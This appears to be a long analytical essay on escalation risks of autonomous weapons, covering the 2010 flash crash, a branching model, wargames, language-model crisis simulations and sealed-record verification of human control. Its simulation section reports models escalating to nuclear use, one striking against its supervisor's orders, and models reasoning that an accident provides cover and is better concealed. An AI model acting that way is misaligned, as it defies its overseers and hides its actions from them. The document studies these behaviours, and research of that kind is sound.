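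Both versions rely on the American stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate trading in futures and shares. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. Its program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

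High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster. The CFTC and SEC found that in one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

Meanwhile the other buyers were disappearing. In a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, SEC adviser Berman (2010) said that standing offers to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts that morning to 15,000 by 2:40 and roughly 1,000 about four minutes later. Offers close to the current price had stayed steady for most of the afternoon, so a trader who watched only those would have seen an ordinary market.

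At 2:45:28 the price of the E-Mini fell 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second on sales of just 1,100 contracts, Duffy (2010) told the Senate on behalf of the exchange's owner. The exchange's software then paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The price dropped by about 5% in the five minutes around the low point and recovered over the next ten.

CME Group (2010), the owner, credits the pause with letting buyers return. It has an interest in that explanation, but the timing fits. According to Berman, the investor placed about half of its order after 2:45, and the price rose anyway, so the sale alone could not have caused the collapse. Kirilenko, an economist at the CFTC, and his co-authors sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts into six types. Consistent with this, they concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made the market more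 volatile by reacting to the selling.

After the pause, while the E-Mini was recovering, the prices of hundreds of individual shares and funds fell to a penny or less. Trading firms told Berman's team that they had pulled back because they had hit their risk limits or could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault. Many firms' own automatic pauses started at different times and worked in different ways.

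The comparison with war holds in several respects. The selling program followed its user's instructions, and most of the harm came from how other programs reacted. Like the NORAD officers of 1979 and 1980, traders had to work out whether they were looking at a real event or a fault. Finding out what had happened also took far longer than the event itself. A dedicated SEC team needed three months just to assemble the share-trading data.

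The comparison with the flash crash fails most seriously over who can stop the process. Altmann and Sauer credit circuit breakers set up by "monitoring authorities", although the five-second pause came from the exchange's own software. One body could halt every E-Mini trade at once because all of them passed through its computers. No one can do this to two rival militaries, as Altmann and Sauer acknowledge and Scharre also points out. A commander who pauses alone may lose weapons to an opponent who does not.

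Two other differences make the military case look worse. Exchanges cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades afterwards, but a missile strike cannot be undone. Exchanges also get far more practice. CME's software paused one market or another 77 times in 2010, while armed forces have no comparable record of their automated weapons meeting a rival's.

But caution has opposite effects in the two settings. When trading firms pulled back in 2010, prices fell further because the market had fewer buyers. A safety rule that shuts a system down when its data look strange would have deepened that crash. In an exchange of fire, the same rule would tend to calm the fighting, because the other side would have one less shot to answer each time a weapon held fire.

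### When does an exchange die out?

A simple branching model helps to show what decides the outcome. It is only illustrative, and its numbers do not describe any real weapon. Suppose that each shot can draw replies from *k* enemy systems, which are those that detect it and can hit back, and that each of them replies with probability *q*. The average number of replies to a shot is then *kq*. Each reply can draw further replies, so the expected total, counting the first shot, is:

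1 + kq + (kq)² + (kq)³ + … = 1/(1 − kq), if kq is below 1

Below 1, the chain always dies out. Above 1, it may still end by chance, but otherwise it continues until the weapons run out or somebody stops it. The table starts with two forces that are close together and whose software responds to any sign of attack. The rest of the table varies their posture.

| Posture | k | q | kq | Expected total shots | Chance the chain runs on |
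|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close together, quick to reply | 30 | 5% | 1.5 | No limit in the model | 60% |
| Farther apart | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 2 | 0% |
| Close together, with a delay to recheck | 30 | 2.5% | 0.75 | 4 | 0% |
| Close together, replying only after a hit | 30 | 2% | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0% |
| All three changes | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0% |

Distance lowers *k* because fewer weapons are in range. A delay lowers *q* if it gives a false track time to disappear, though it could also raise *k* by letting more systems come within reach. Rules of engagement, the orders that set when a force may fire, mainly affect *q*. Requiring a person to order every reply would eliminate automatic replies, but people could still order replies themselves. A crisis raises both numbers because forces gather and commanders loosen their rules.

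Near the threshold, a small change in *kq* greatly changes the expected total, which is 10 shots when *kq* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. No realistic exercise could measure *kq* precisely enough to tell these values apart, particularly since it depends partly on the rival's software.

Speed affects how much time people have to intervene, though it isn't in the formula. With *kq* at 1.5, six rounds of replies bring the expected total to about 32 shots. If each round takes two seconds, the six rounds take 12 seconds. If people take five minutes to decide on each reply, they take half an hour, which is enough time for a telephone call. Slower weapons therefore give someone a chance to end a chain, even if they are no less likely to start one.

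One side can sometimes end the chain by itself, because the exchange dies out if the product of the two sides' average numbers of replies per shot is below one. Suppose one side's weapons answer each shot with an average of two. If the other side limits its own to 0.4, the product is 0.8 and the exchange dies out. If the restrained side fired the first shot by mistake, however, it would expect to fire 5 shots in all and receive 10. Either bookseller could likewise have stopped their spiral by choosing a lower multiplier. The product also explains why Altmann and Sauer limit their claim to rivals that both have autonomous weapons, since a side without them makes few automatic replies, which keeps the product low.

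The table is based on the assumption that each system errs independently, which is doubtful if they share software. Suppose that in the first posture all 30 systems reply together or none do. A shot still draws 1.5 replies on average, but the chance that the chain never dies out falls from 60% to about 3%. The first shot draws no reply in 95% of cases and 30 replies at once in the other 5%, so such a force could look safe through years of exercises.

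The model also leaves out everything that happens once governments learn of the shooting. It does not account for the two sides running out of weapons, which would happen quickly in a small swarm.

### Would commanders give up control?

Horowitz makes the main counterargument, though he does not think the available evidence can settle the matter. His 2019 article *When Speed Kills* examined the two properties at the centre of the dispute, faster operations and less human control on the battlefield. In 2026 he argued that many pessimistic scenarios assume militaries will act against their own interests. Commanders want weapons that work, and they like to control them, especially the most destructive ones. Leaders also try to avoid commitments that would take escalation decisions out of their hands. If automation looks dangerous, they may use less of it.

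There is some evidence of this caution. The US Air Force planned for a crew when it was developing its nuclear-capable B-21 bomber. Robin Rand, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said in 2016 that he liked having "the man in the loop". In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the US government promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz also cites surveys from about a decade ago in which soldiers calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with the same capabilities.

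But caution can wear off, as it did with Patriot's automatic mode. Horowitz himself thinks the danger is greatest when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy an algorithm that is still unreliable. He also accepts that the speed of conventional war could put pressure on nuclear forces. A government that fears losing within hours might authorize local commanders in advance to launch nuclear weapons, or plan to launch as soon as it receives a warning.

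In Horowitz's theory, states that doubt their second-strike capability have the strongest incentive to automate. He expects countries such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. He adds that authoritarian governments may like machines because they distrust their own soldiers.

Russia is a difficult case for the theory. It has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, despite having one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because it sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's. That is reasonable, but if a large arsenal does not guarantee confidence, it is harder to predict which states will automate. The theory needs a measure of confidence that does not depend on what a state later builds.

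Automation can also give leaders confidence. By some accounts, the Soviet Union built Perimeter partly so that its leaders could wait before responding to a warning, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they were killed. Automating the decision to retaliate might therefore make the response to a warning less hurried, although it would add the risk of a machine error.

The theory covers nuclear forces, while Altmann and Sauer are mainly concerned with conventional swarms. A government could keep people firmly in charge of its missiles and still let a drone in a strait fire by itself, because the stakes of each shot seem smaller. But if swarms made nuclear submarines or mobile launchers easier to find, they would reduce the confidence that Horowitz relies on, and so increase the incentive to automate nuclear forces. He doubts this will happen soon, because an attacker would have to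 track many launchers at once and hit them all before they moved, and underwater drones have limited power and poor communications. These obstacles are more reassuring for a state with a large submarine force than for one with a few dozen launchers.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

A clash between automated forces may also be less likely to lead to war because a government is under less pressure to retaliate when nobody dies. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes on Iran and then called them off, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the United States protested but did not strike back.

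Two incidents cannot show what would have happened if the aircraft had carried crews, and presidents have other reasons to hold back. But Trump himself cited the absence of a crew as a reason for restraint, and his reasoning is plausible.

For the same reason, governments are more willing to take risks with uncrewed weapons. Altmann and Sauer argue that these weapons make it politically easier to use force, and they cite a wargame in support. A state might send drones where it would not send pilots, and its rival might shoot at them more freely. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, if governments retaliated for half of the crews they lost and a tenth of the drones, replacing aircrew with drones would reduce retaliation only if it caused fewer than five times as many shootdowns.

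Software will not hold back as a president might unless someone has written that restraint into its rules. A program that answers every shot will do so whether or not the shot killed anyone. But cheap drones weaken the claim that a commander must use them or lose them. If losing ten is tolerable, the others can wait for an order, which lowers *q* and leaves time to find the error. Waiting is much harder when the swarm is protecting a ship with 200 sailors. The pressure to reply automatically is therefore greatest in the defence of crewed ships and bases, where many governments already accept automatic replies.

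## Wargames and simulated crises

There is no public record of a real crisis in which two automated forces traded fire, so researchers have had to simulate them. In a wargame, people play leaders or commanders, and umpires or fixed rules decide the results of their moves. More recently, researchers have given the same roles to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both methods could show how a government reacts to losing a drone or to a misfiring weapon, although most of the games below had other purposes.

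### RAND's game of 2020

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, reported a wargame set in a future East Asia. China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all deployed many autonomous systems. On the American and Japanese side, people made most of the decisions and machines did most of the fighting. China left many decisions to AI but relied heavily on crewed vessels.

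Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the game's moves in December 2020. China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI advisory system, which did little harm because the carrier was not very modern. The United States and Japan then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous, and China only watched.

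China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China moved to unrestricted submarine operations, and Japan lost an uncrewed cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. China then declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if play had continued.

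The escalation in RAND's game looks more like ordinary misreading than a "flash war". RAND says the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but that is hard to see in the published sequence of events. Although speed may have mattered within a move, the turning points were a blockade that confused the other side and a decision to kill a crew in retaliation for lost machines.

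The game also casts some doubt on the idea that a crisis stays calm when the losses are uncrewed. Attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft may have seemed low-risk to China, but the losses accumulated until its opponents responded with lethal force. According to the Sasakawa account, RAND concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines are exposed to fire, and more likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed. That is plausible, but one game with one side of each kind cannot establish it, and the side that relied on human decisions was the first to kill anyone.

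Players also used their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. If real commanders did the same, more weapons would be in automatic mode in a crisis. The setting is also a poor signal, because a rival cannot easily see which mode a ship's missile defences are in. This may be one reason China did not react to the exercise, though it may instead have noticed the setting and chosen to ignore it.

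RAND called its report "exploratory" and recommended games with more scenarios. A single game can reveal a route to war that planners had not considered, such as an AI's blockade that the other side cannot interpret. But it cannot show how likely that route is, because another group of players might have ignored the destroyer.

### Experiments with people

Researchers learn more from wargames when they run the same crisis many times and change one detail. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the American political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg put national security professionals through crises in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Those who lost a drone were more restrained, and he checked the result with a survey experiment. This is better evidence than the American drone losses of 2019 and 2023 that losing an uncrewed aircraft lowers the pressure to retaliate. But an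 enemy destroying a drone is a different provocation from an autonomous weapon killing someone by mistake.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) did include such a mistake in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia, and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis near the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels.

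In the first of two moves, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether the weapon was accurate and whether its crew was well trained. In the second move, the teams learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. They then planned a response to China, which was randomly assigned to be either seeking to escalate or trying to preserve the status quo.

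China's posture affected what the teams chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically significant effect. With 48 teams, the study was too small to show that experts ignore whether a weapon works, which would be worrying if true. If half the teams received each version, the study would reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 50% to 85% in the share choosing a given action.

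After the misfire, most teams chose aggressive actions in the second move, even though their own weapon had caused the deaths. Of the teams that had made de-escalatory choices in the first move, 65% (plus or minus roughly 15 percentage points) did so, compared with 94% of those that had been aggressive from the start.

The misfire happened in every game, so there was no comparison group, and the teams might have been just as aggressive without it. They also represented the country at fault and knew that the weapon had not worked as intended. In a real incident the greater danger is on the other side, where officials have to guess whether the launch was intentional, as Pakistan's did when the BrahMos landed.

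In early 2023, the think tank CSIS ran crisis games for *Algorithmic Stability* with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security, and randomly varied how much they knew about a rival's use of AI. This design can test how people behave when they are unsure how automated their opponent is. Testing how they respond to a malfunction would require varying the malfunction too.

### Language models as national leaders

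Experts are expensive and hard to schedule, while a language model can play hundreds of games in a few hours. Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate teams in the same Taiwan crisis, with 80 games for each setup. In each game, a single model wrote the whole team's discussion and then its decisions.

The simulated teams behaved much like the human ones on about half of the 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, chose 16 of the actions about as often as people did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed with one another. Describing them all as "strict pacifists" or all as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which is a serious defect in a simulation of a human team. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the researchers added the president's priorities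 to the instructions, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. It may have given more weight to the first priority, protecting American lives.

The best-known early experiment with language models as national decision-makers is by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that they tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat. The models' options ranged from messages and trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences of their moves. Rivera and colleagues scored each action on a scale that rose steeply with severity, so a nuclear strike counted for far more than a threat.

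All five models showed statistically significant escalation early in the simulations, and some of it was sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. Violent and nuclear actions were rare, although most models took them at least occasionally. When scores rise steeply with severity, a few extreme actions can dominate an average, so the rare strikes and the overall trend toward escalation need to be analyzed separately.

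Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. Better reasoning did not remove the risk, and in some simulations a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play against each other: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Each side led one of two nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

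On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number for his analysis but showed the models only the descriptions.

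| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in games without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins in games with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or a higher option | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The wins do not include games in which a model played itself. Payne writes that 95% of games, or 20 of the 21, involved tactical nuclear use. That figure appears to count every option from limited nuclear use upwards, and two of the higher options are threats against cities, so some of those 20 games may have contained such a threat but no nuclear explosion.

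No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 changed the most under a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost all four games it played against other models. With one, it used the most extreme options and won six of eight. If the deadline made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the win rates alone are suggestive but not conclusive. The change in conduct is stronger evidence, because GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use or higher in all eight games with a deadline and in only one of the six without. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he cannot fully separate the two effects.

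### What causes the escalation?

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. An all-out nuclear launch counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could still win. The simulated states also had no citizens to lose, whereas a human leader would have to live in the country that the enemy then attacked. Refusing to concede may therefore just be a good strategy under these rules.

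The scenarios also pushed the players toward escalation. One stated that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Another warned of regime destruction and added that "all options must be considered".

Payne reasonably replies that the same rules and descriptions produced very different games. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game. The models also kept their distinctive styles when they switched sides. So the rules cannot be the whole explanation. He also says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He wants to learn how such models reason before governments rely on their advice.

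Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a different result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. The analysts then gave one state, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides still found a way out. The calm surprised both analysts. In a third version, they gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used.

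This suggests that the goal matters a great deal, since it was the main change between the second and third versions. But each version had only a few runs. League and Dawson also cannot tell whether the open goals or the free choice of moves made their first two versions calmer than Payne's games. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the two features separately. Neither result rules out the other, because a model may have a tendency to escalate that appears only when the game rewards winning.

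Running a thousand games with one model would measure its bias precisely, but would not show how far its choices are from a human leader's. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning. In a set of Napoleonic games, League and Dawson found that France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The same habit could distort tests of false alarms. A model that receives a satellite warning of five missiles may repeat Stanislav Petrov's 1983 judgement that the alarm was false, so the test would need an alarm that does not resemble his.

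These experiments also provide very little evidence about the software inside a weapon, which may have to react in a fraction of a second. Payne's players wrote about 780,000 words, or nearly 1,200 for each decision. Their role is closer to that of an adviser who explains to a minister what a shootdown probably means. Such an adviser would not cause a machine's error, but could make the crisis that follows worse.

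### Games that include an accident

Payne built accidents into his games. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or any more escalatory action, the simulation had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing that choice with one that was one to three steps more escalatory. Only the model whose choice was replaced was told that the action was unintended. It could disclose this in a public statement, but the opponent otherwise saw only the action.

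About 86% of the games had at least one accident. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from accidents, both involving GPT-5.2. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning. In the other, it had chosen several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and the accident moved it up three steps. In the third war, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

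The private reasoning that Payne quotes suggests that the side at fault would probably not admit an accident. Claude wrote that an accident could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. GPT-5.2 and Gemini each described appearing more reckless than they were as an advantage. In another game, Claude expressed concern that its accident might have exposed its reluctance to escalate. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the models hid an accident, but they show a motive for silence that human governments could share.

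Payne's simulated accidents differ from most errors involving automated weapons. They could happen only to a player already making nuclear threats or using nuclear weapons, so they resemble an unauthorised launch late in a crisis more than a ship's gun firing at a patrol aircraft when there is no crisis. They were also more likely when the model rated the risk of miscalculation as high. Tense turns therefore had more accidents, and simply comparing turns with and without an accident would confuse the effect of the accident with that of the tension.

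A better test would be set in peacetime, with human players on the side that was hit. Each team would learn that a rival's weapon had destroyed one of the team's aircraft. The organisers would randomly vary whether the rival had fired deliberately or its software had failed, and would give the team the evidence that would realistically be available in each case. They could also vary whether the aircraft had a crew, whether the rival telephoned within the hour, and whether it offered its records. The main measure would be whether the team retaliated before it had established the cause.

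The test would need many players. Suppose half of the teams would retaliate without a telephone call and 30% would with one. Researchers would need roughly 90 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the teams were the same size as those Lamparth and colleagues used, that would take about 800 experts, nearly four times as many as they recruited, and each further comparison could require more. Before the experts arrive, language models could help the organisers find confusing instructions and choose which details to vary.

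## Checking human control after an attack with sealed records

The AI players in Payne's simulated nuclear crises identified advantages in keeping quiet about an accident. A government could have a similar motive if it had promised that a person would order every attack and one of its weapons then attacked by itself. Its rivals would therefore want evidence, beyond the government's own statement, that a person had ordered the attack.

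Gubrud and Altmann (2013) point out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that states regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and on "dumdum" bullets, which expand in the body, although neither ban has compliance measures. But an army loses little by giving up those weapons, whereas an autonomous weapon might win a battle by firing first, so a state that obeyed a ban on autonomous weapons would have more to fear from one that cheated.

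### Why inspection beforehand fails

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to verify than a ban on autonomous ones alone, because inspectors can see bomb bays, guns and missile mounts. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, would prefer the broader ban but thinks it is too late for one, since about 40 countries already have armed drones. He therefore proposes allowing remotely operated weapons and forbidding autonomous ones. But the same drone can operate in either mode. Altmann and Sauer write that the difference may be little more than a checkbox on a screen, and Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, agrees that it "might be just a setting".

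An inspector would have to read the software to find that setting. Altmann and Sauer expect every state to refuse. A rival who knew the code could look for ways to defeat the weapon. Even if a state agreed, its engineers could restore the autonomous version within minutes of the inspection.

Inspectors faced a similar problem after the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the banned Soviet SS-20 looked identical to the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can tell banned software from permitted software in this way. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet give evidence that every expert would accept.

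In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) tries to make inspection acceptable by limiting it to the parts of a drone's software that control the release of weapons. The rest would stay secret, and inspectors would assume that it contained AI. A checkpoint between the two would block any order to fire from the secret part. Inspectors would then trace every route by which an order to fire could arrive, and the drone would pass if every route led back to a person.

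This would reduce the secrecy problem, although Mittelsteadt expects many existing weapons would need substantial redesign. He also concedes that a state could change the code straight after the visit. One of his remedies is to keep a digital fingerprint of the approved code and check the code against it at the next visit. But a match would show only that the approved code was there on both days, and a mismatch would often have an innocent cause, because armed forces update software for many reasons. Another remedy is a monitor that looks for unfamiliar patterns in the radiation a computer gives off as it runs. He presents both as ideas for engineers to investigate.

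Mittelsteadt also suggests looking for specialised AI chips as a quick first check. This would miss a Phalanx, which selects its own targets by preset rules. It could also miss a small drone, which he accepts might run AI on an ordinary processor.

Some researchers want to build verification into the weapon itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes tamper-resistant chips that could confirm how a drone is configured. It presents this idea as speculative and says that ensuring nobody swaps the chip during a conflict is "a very difficult problem".

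### How the sealed records would work

Mark Gubrud, then at Princeton University, and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking after each attack whether a person had ordered it, instead of trying to prove what a weapon is able to do. The state would keep a full record, and an international treaty body would hold a seal that reveals nothing about the record's contents but shows whether anyone has changed them.

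The seal is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the record. In Mittelsteadt's example, a common hash function called SHA-256 turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. Changing one letter would produce a completely different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the text.

The first record comes from the operator's console and contains the video and other data shown on the screen, the operator's commands, and a separate video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also identifies the operator and the responsible commander, who might each carry a physical key that the weapon needs in order to work. When the operator orders an attack, the console saves the data leading up to the order. A "glass box" attached to the console stores a hash of this record and the time of the order. It is called a glass box, in contrast to a "black box", because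 its hardware and software would be open for anyone to examine.

The weapon keeps a second record and has its own glass box, which detects the shot, notes the time and stores a hash of the weapon's data. Straight after the attack, the console also sends its hash and time to the weapon's box. Finding them there is evidence that the console and the weapon were in contact.

Inspectors from the treaty body would visit periodically to copy the contents of the boxes and check that they were working and properly installed. In his 2024 version, Altmann adds that a state could instead gather the codes on a national server, from which the treaty body would download them over a secure link. Months later, the treaty body could ask for the original record of a particular attack, recompute its hash, and compare it with the code it already held.

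The table follows an invented strike on a rocket launcher.

| Time | What happens | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 14:02:50 | The launcher appears on the operator's screen | The console saves the picture and films the operator's hands |
| 14:03:12 | The operator selects the launcher | The console saves the selection |
| 14:03:21.4 | The operator orders the attack | The console's glass box stores a hash of the record and this time |
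| 14:03:22.1 | The drone fires a missile | The drone's glass box stores this time and a hash of the drone's data |
| 14:03:22.6 | The console's hash and time reach the drone | The drone's glass box stores them |
| 20 March | Inspectors visit the base | The treaty body copies the codes from both boxes |
| 12 October | The treaty body asks about this attack | The state hands over both records, and their hashes match |

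The order came 0.7 seconds before the shot, so it could have caused the shot. If the drone had attacked by itself, its box would contain a record of a shot with no earlier order from the console. An officer who noticed and pressed the button afterwards would create an order timed after the shot. To show which came first, the two clocks must agree to well within 0.7 seconds, which could be difficult if they rely on satellite signals that the enemy is jamming.

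By October the state may have learned that the strike killed civilians and may wish the record were different. Any alteration would change the hash, though the state could still refuse to hand the record over.

If someone stole the treaty body's database, the times stored beside the hashes would show how many attacks a state had made and when. Gubrud and Altmann write that the thief would find only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes. A state could avoid this leak by sealing the time as well and revealing it only when the treaty body asks about that attack.

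### Weapons that do not fit the scheme

Many drones attack by crashing into their target, which also destroys the glass box. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station before impact, and that the station compute and store both hashes. Both hashes would then come from equipment in the same place, so one could no longer independently confirm the other. Jamming could also cut the link before the data arrive. Resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons to make a drone autonomous, so records would tend to go missing where the temptation to cheat is greatest. Altmann acknowledges that these weapons still need their own rules.

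The number of drones is a further problem. Kallenborn writes that Russia and Ukraine have both built and fielded more than a million drones. Altmann calls the extra cost of recording negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. This is plausible for a large drone that flies for years, but less so for a cheap one that makes a single flight.

Gubrud and Altmann would also exempt certain close-in defences against missiles and shells, on these conditions:

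- The weapon protects a vehicle or place with people in it.
- The attack is too fast for people to respond to.
- An accountable person supervises the weapon and has as much information and time to stop it as possible.
- If there is time for a person to decide, the weapon waits until safety compels it to fire.
- The weapon never attacks people by itself.

These terms are stricter than current American policy in at least one respect. The Pentagon's waiver covers guns that guard uncrewed vessels, but these terms would not. The duty to wait could also prevent some accidents, and might have prevented the Tornado shootdown of 2003.

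The exemption would still cover a Phalanx on a crewed ship, even in peacetime. In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann wanted exempt weapons to keep sealed records too, but by 2024 Altmann listed including them as something to investigate. Since there would be no order to fire, the record would have to show other things, such as that someone had chosen the automatic mode and was watching, and how fast the target appeared to be moving. A gun that shot down a patrol aircraft because of a tracking fault might still meet all these criteria.

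### How many attacks to check

In a long war the treaty body could not examine every attack. Altmann suggests choosing some at random and others on challenge, when there are signs from outside that no person was in control. If a share *p* of all attacks were autonomous and the treaty body checked *n* attacks at random, the chance of finding at least one autonomous attack would be:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

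Suppose 5% of the attacks were autonomous. Each check then has a 95% chance of landing on a lawful attack. The chance that all 59 checks land on lawful attacks is 0.95^59, or 4.85%, so the treaty body has about a 95% chance of catching the state at least once.

| Share of attacks that were autonomous | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
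| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the total number of attacks is large, it hardly affects how many need checking, so 59 checks would be enough for 5,000 attacks or for 500,000. Small conflicts are harder to check. If a state made 200 attacks and two were autonomous, the treaty body would have to check 155 of the 200.

Random checks work well against a state that breaks the rule routinely, but they are very unlikely to find a single accident. If one attack in 10,000 was autonomous, a random sample of 59 would include it about 0.6% of the time. If a weapon shoots down a rival's aircraft, though, the rival will know which attack to ask about.

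This calculation holds only if every attack is registered. Suppose a state made 1,000 attacks, of which 50 were autonomous, and used unregistered weapons for 45 of those 50. Only five of the 955 registered attacks would be autonomous, and the chance that 59 checks would find an autonomous attack would fall from about 95% to about 27%. If the state used unregistered weapons for all 50, the chance would be zero.

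It also assumes that inspectors recognise an autonomous attack whenever they check one. If forged records fooled them half the time, they would need 119 checks at the 5% level. They would also need a rule for missing records, because an honest army will lose some when the enemy destroys its control stations and a dishonest army can falsely claim that this happened. Treating every missing record as a violation would be unfair to the honest army, but the dishonest one would exploit a treaty that accepted excuses. A compromise would be to investigate a state whose records go missing more often than its equipment losses explain.

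### What a seal does not prove

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a paper about logs for AI agents, says a hash is meant to prove that a record existed and that nobody has altered it since. It also lists several threats that a hash does not remove, all of which have counterparts in weapons. They include communication missing from the log, false entries, and a mismatch between the action a person approved and the one the system carried out.

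A state could forge the record before sealing it. The drone might choose its own target while software at the console issued an order in the operator's name and added a ready-made video of hands on the controls. The state would have to do this during the attack, because the glass box stores the time, and the false record would have to fit the drone's data. That is harder than editing a file months later, but a state that planned to cheat could automate it. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. They rely on the physical keys, the two matching records and the inspection of the boxes. In 2024 Altmann wrote that researchers still needed to study cheating systematically.

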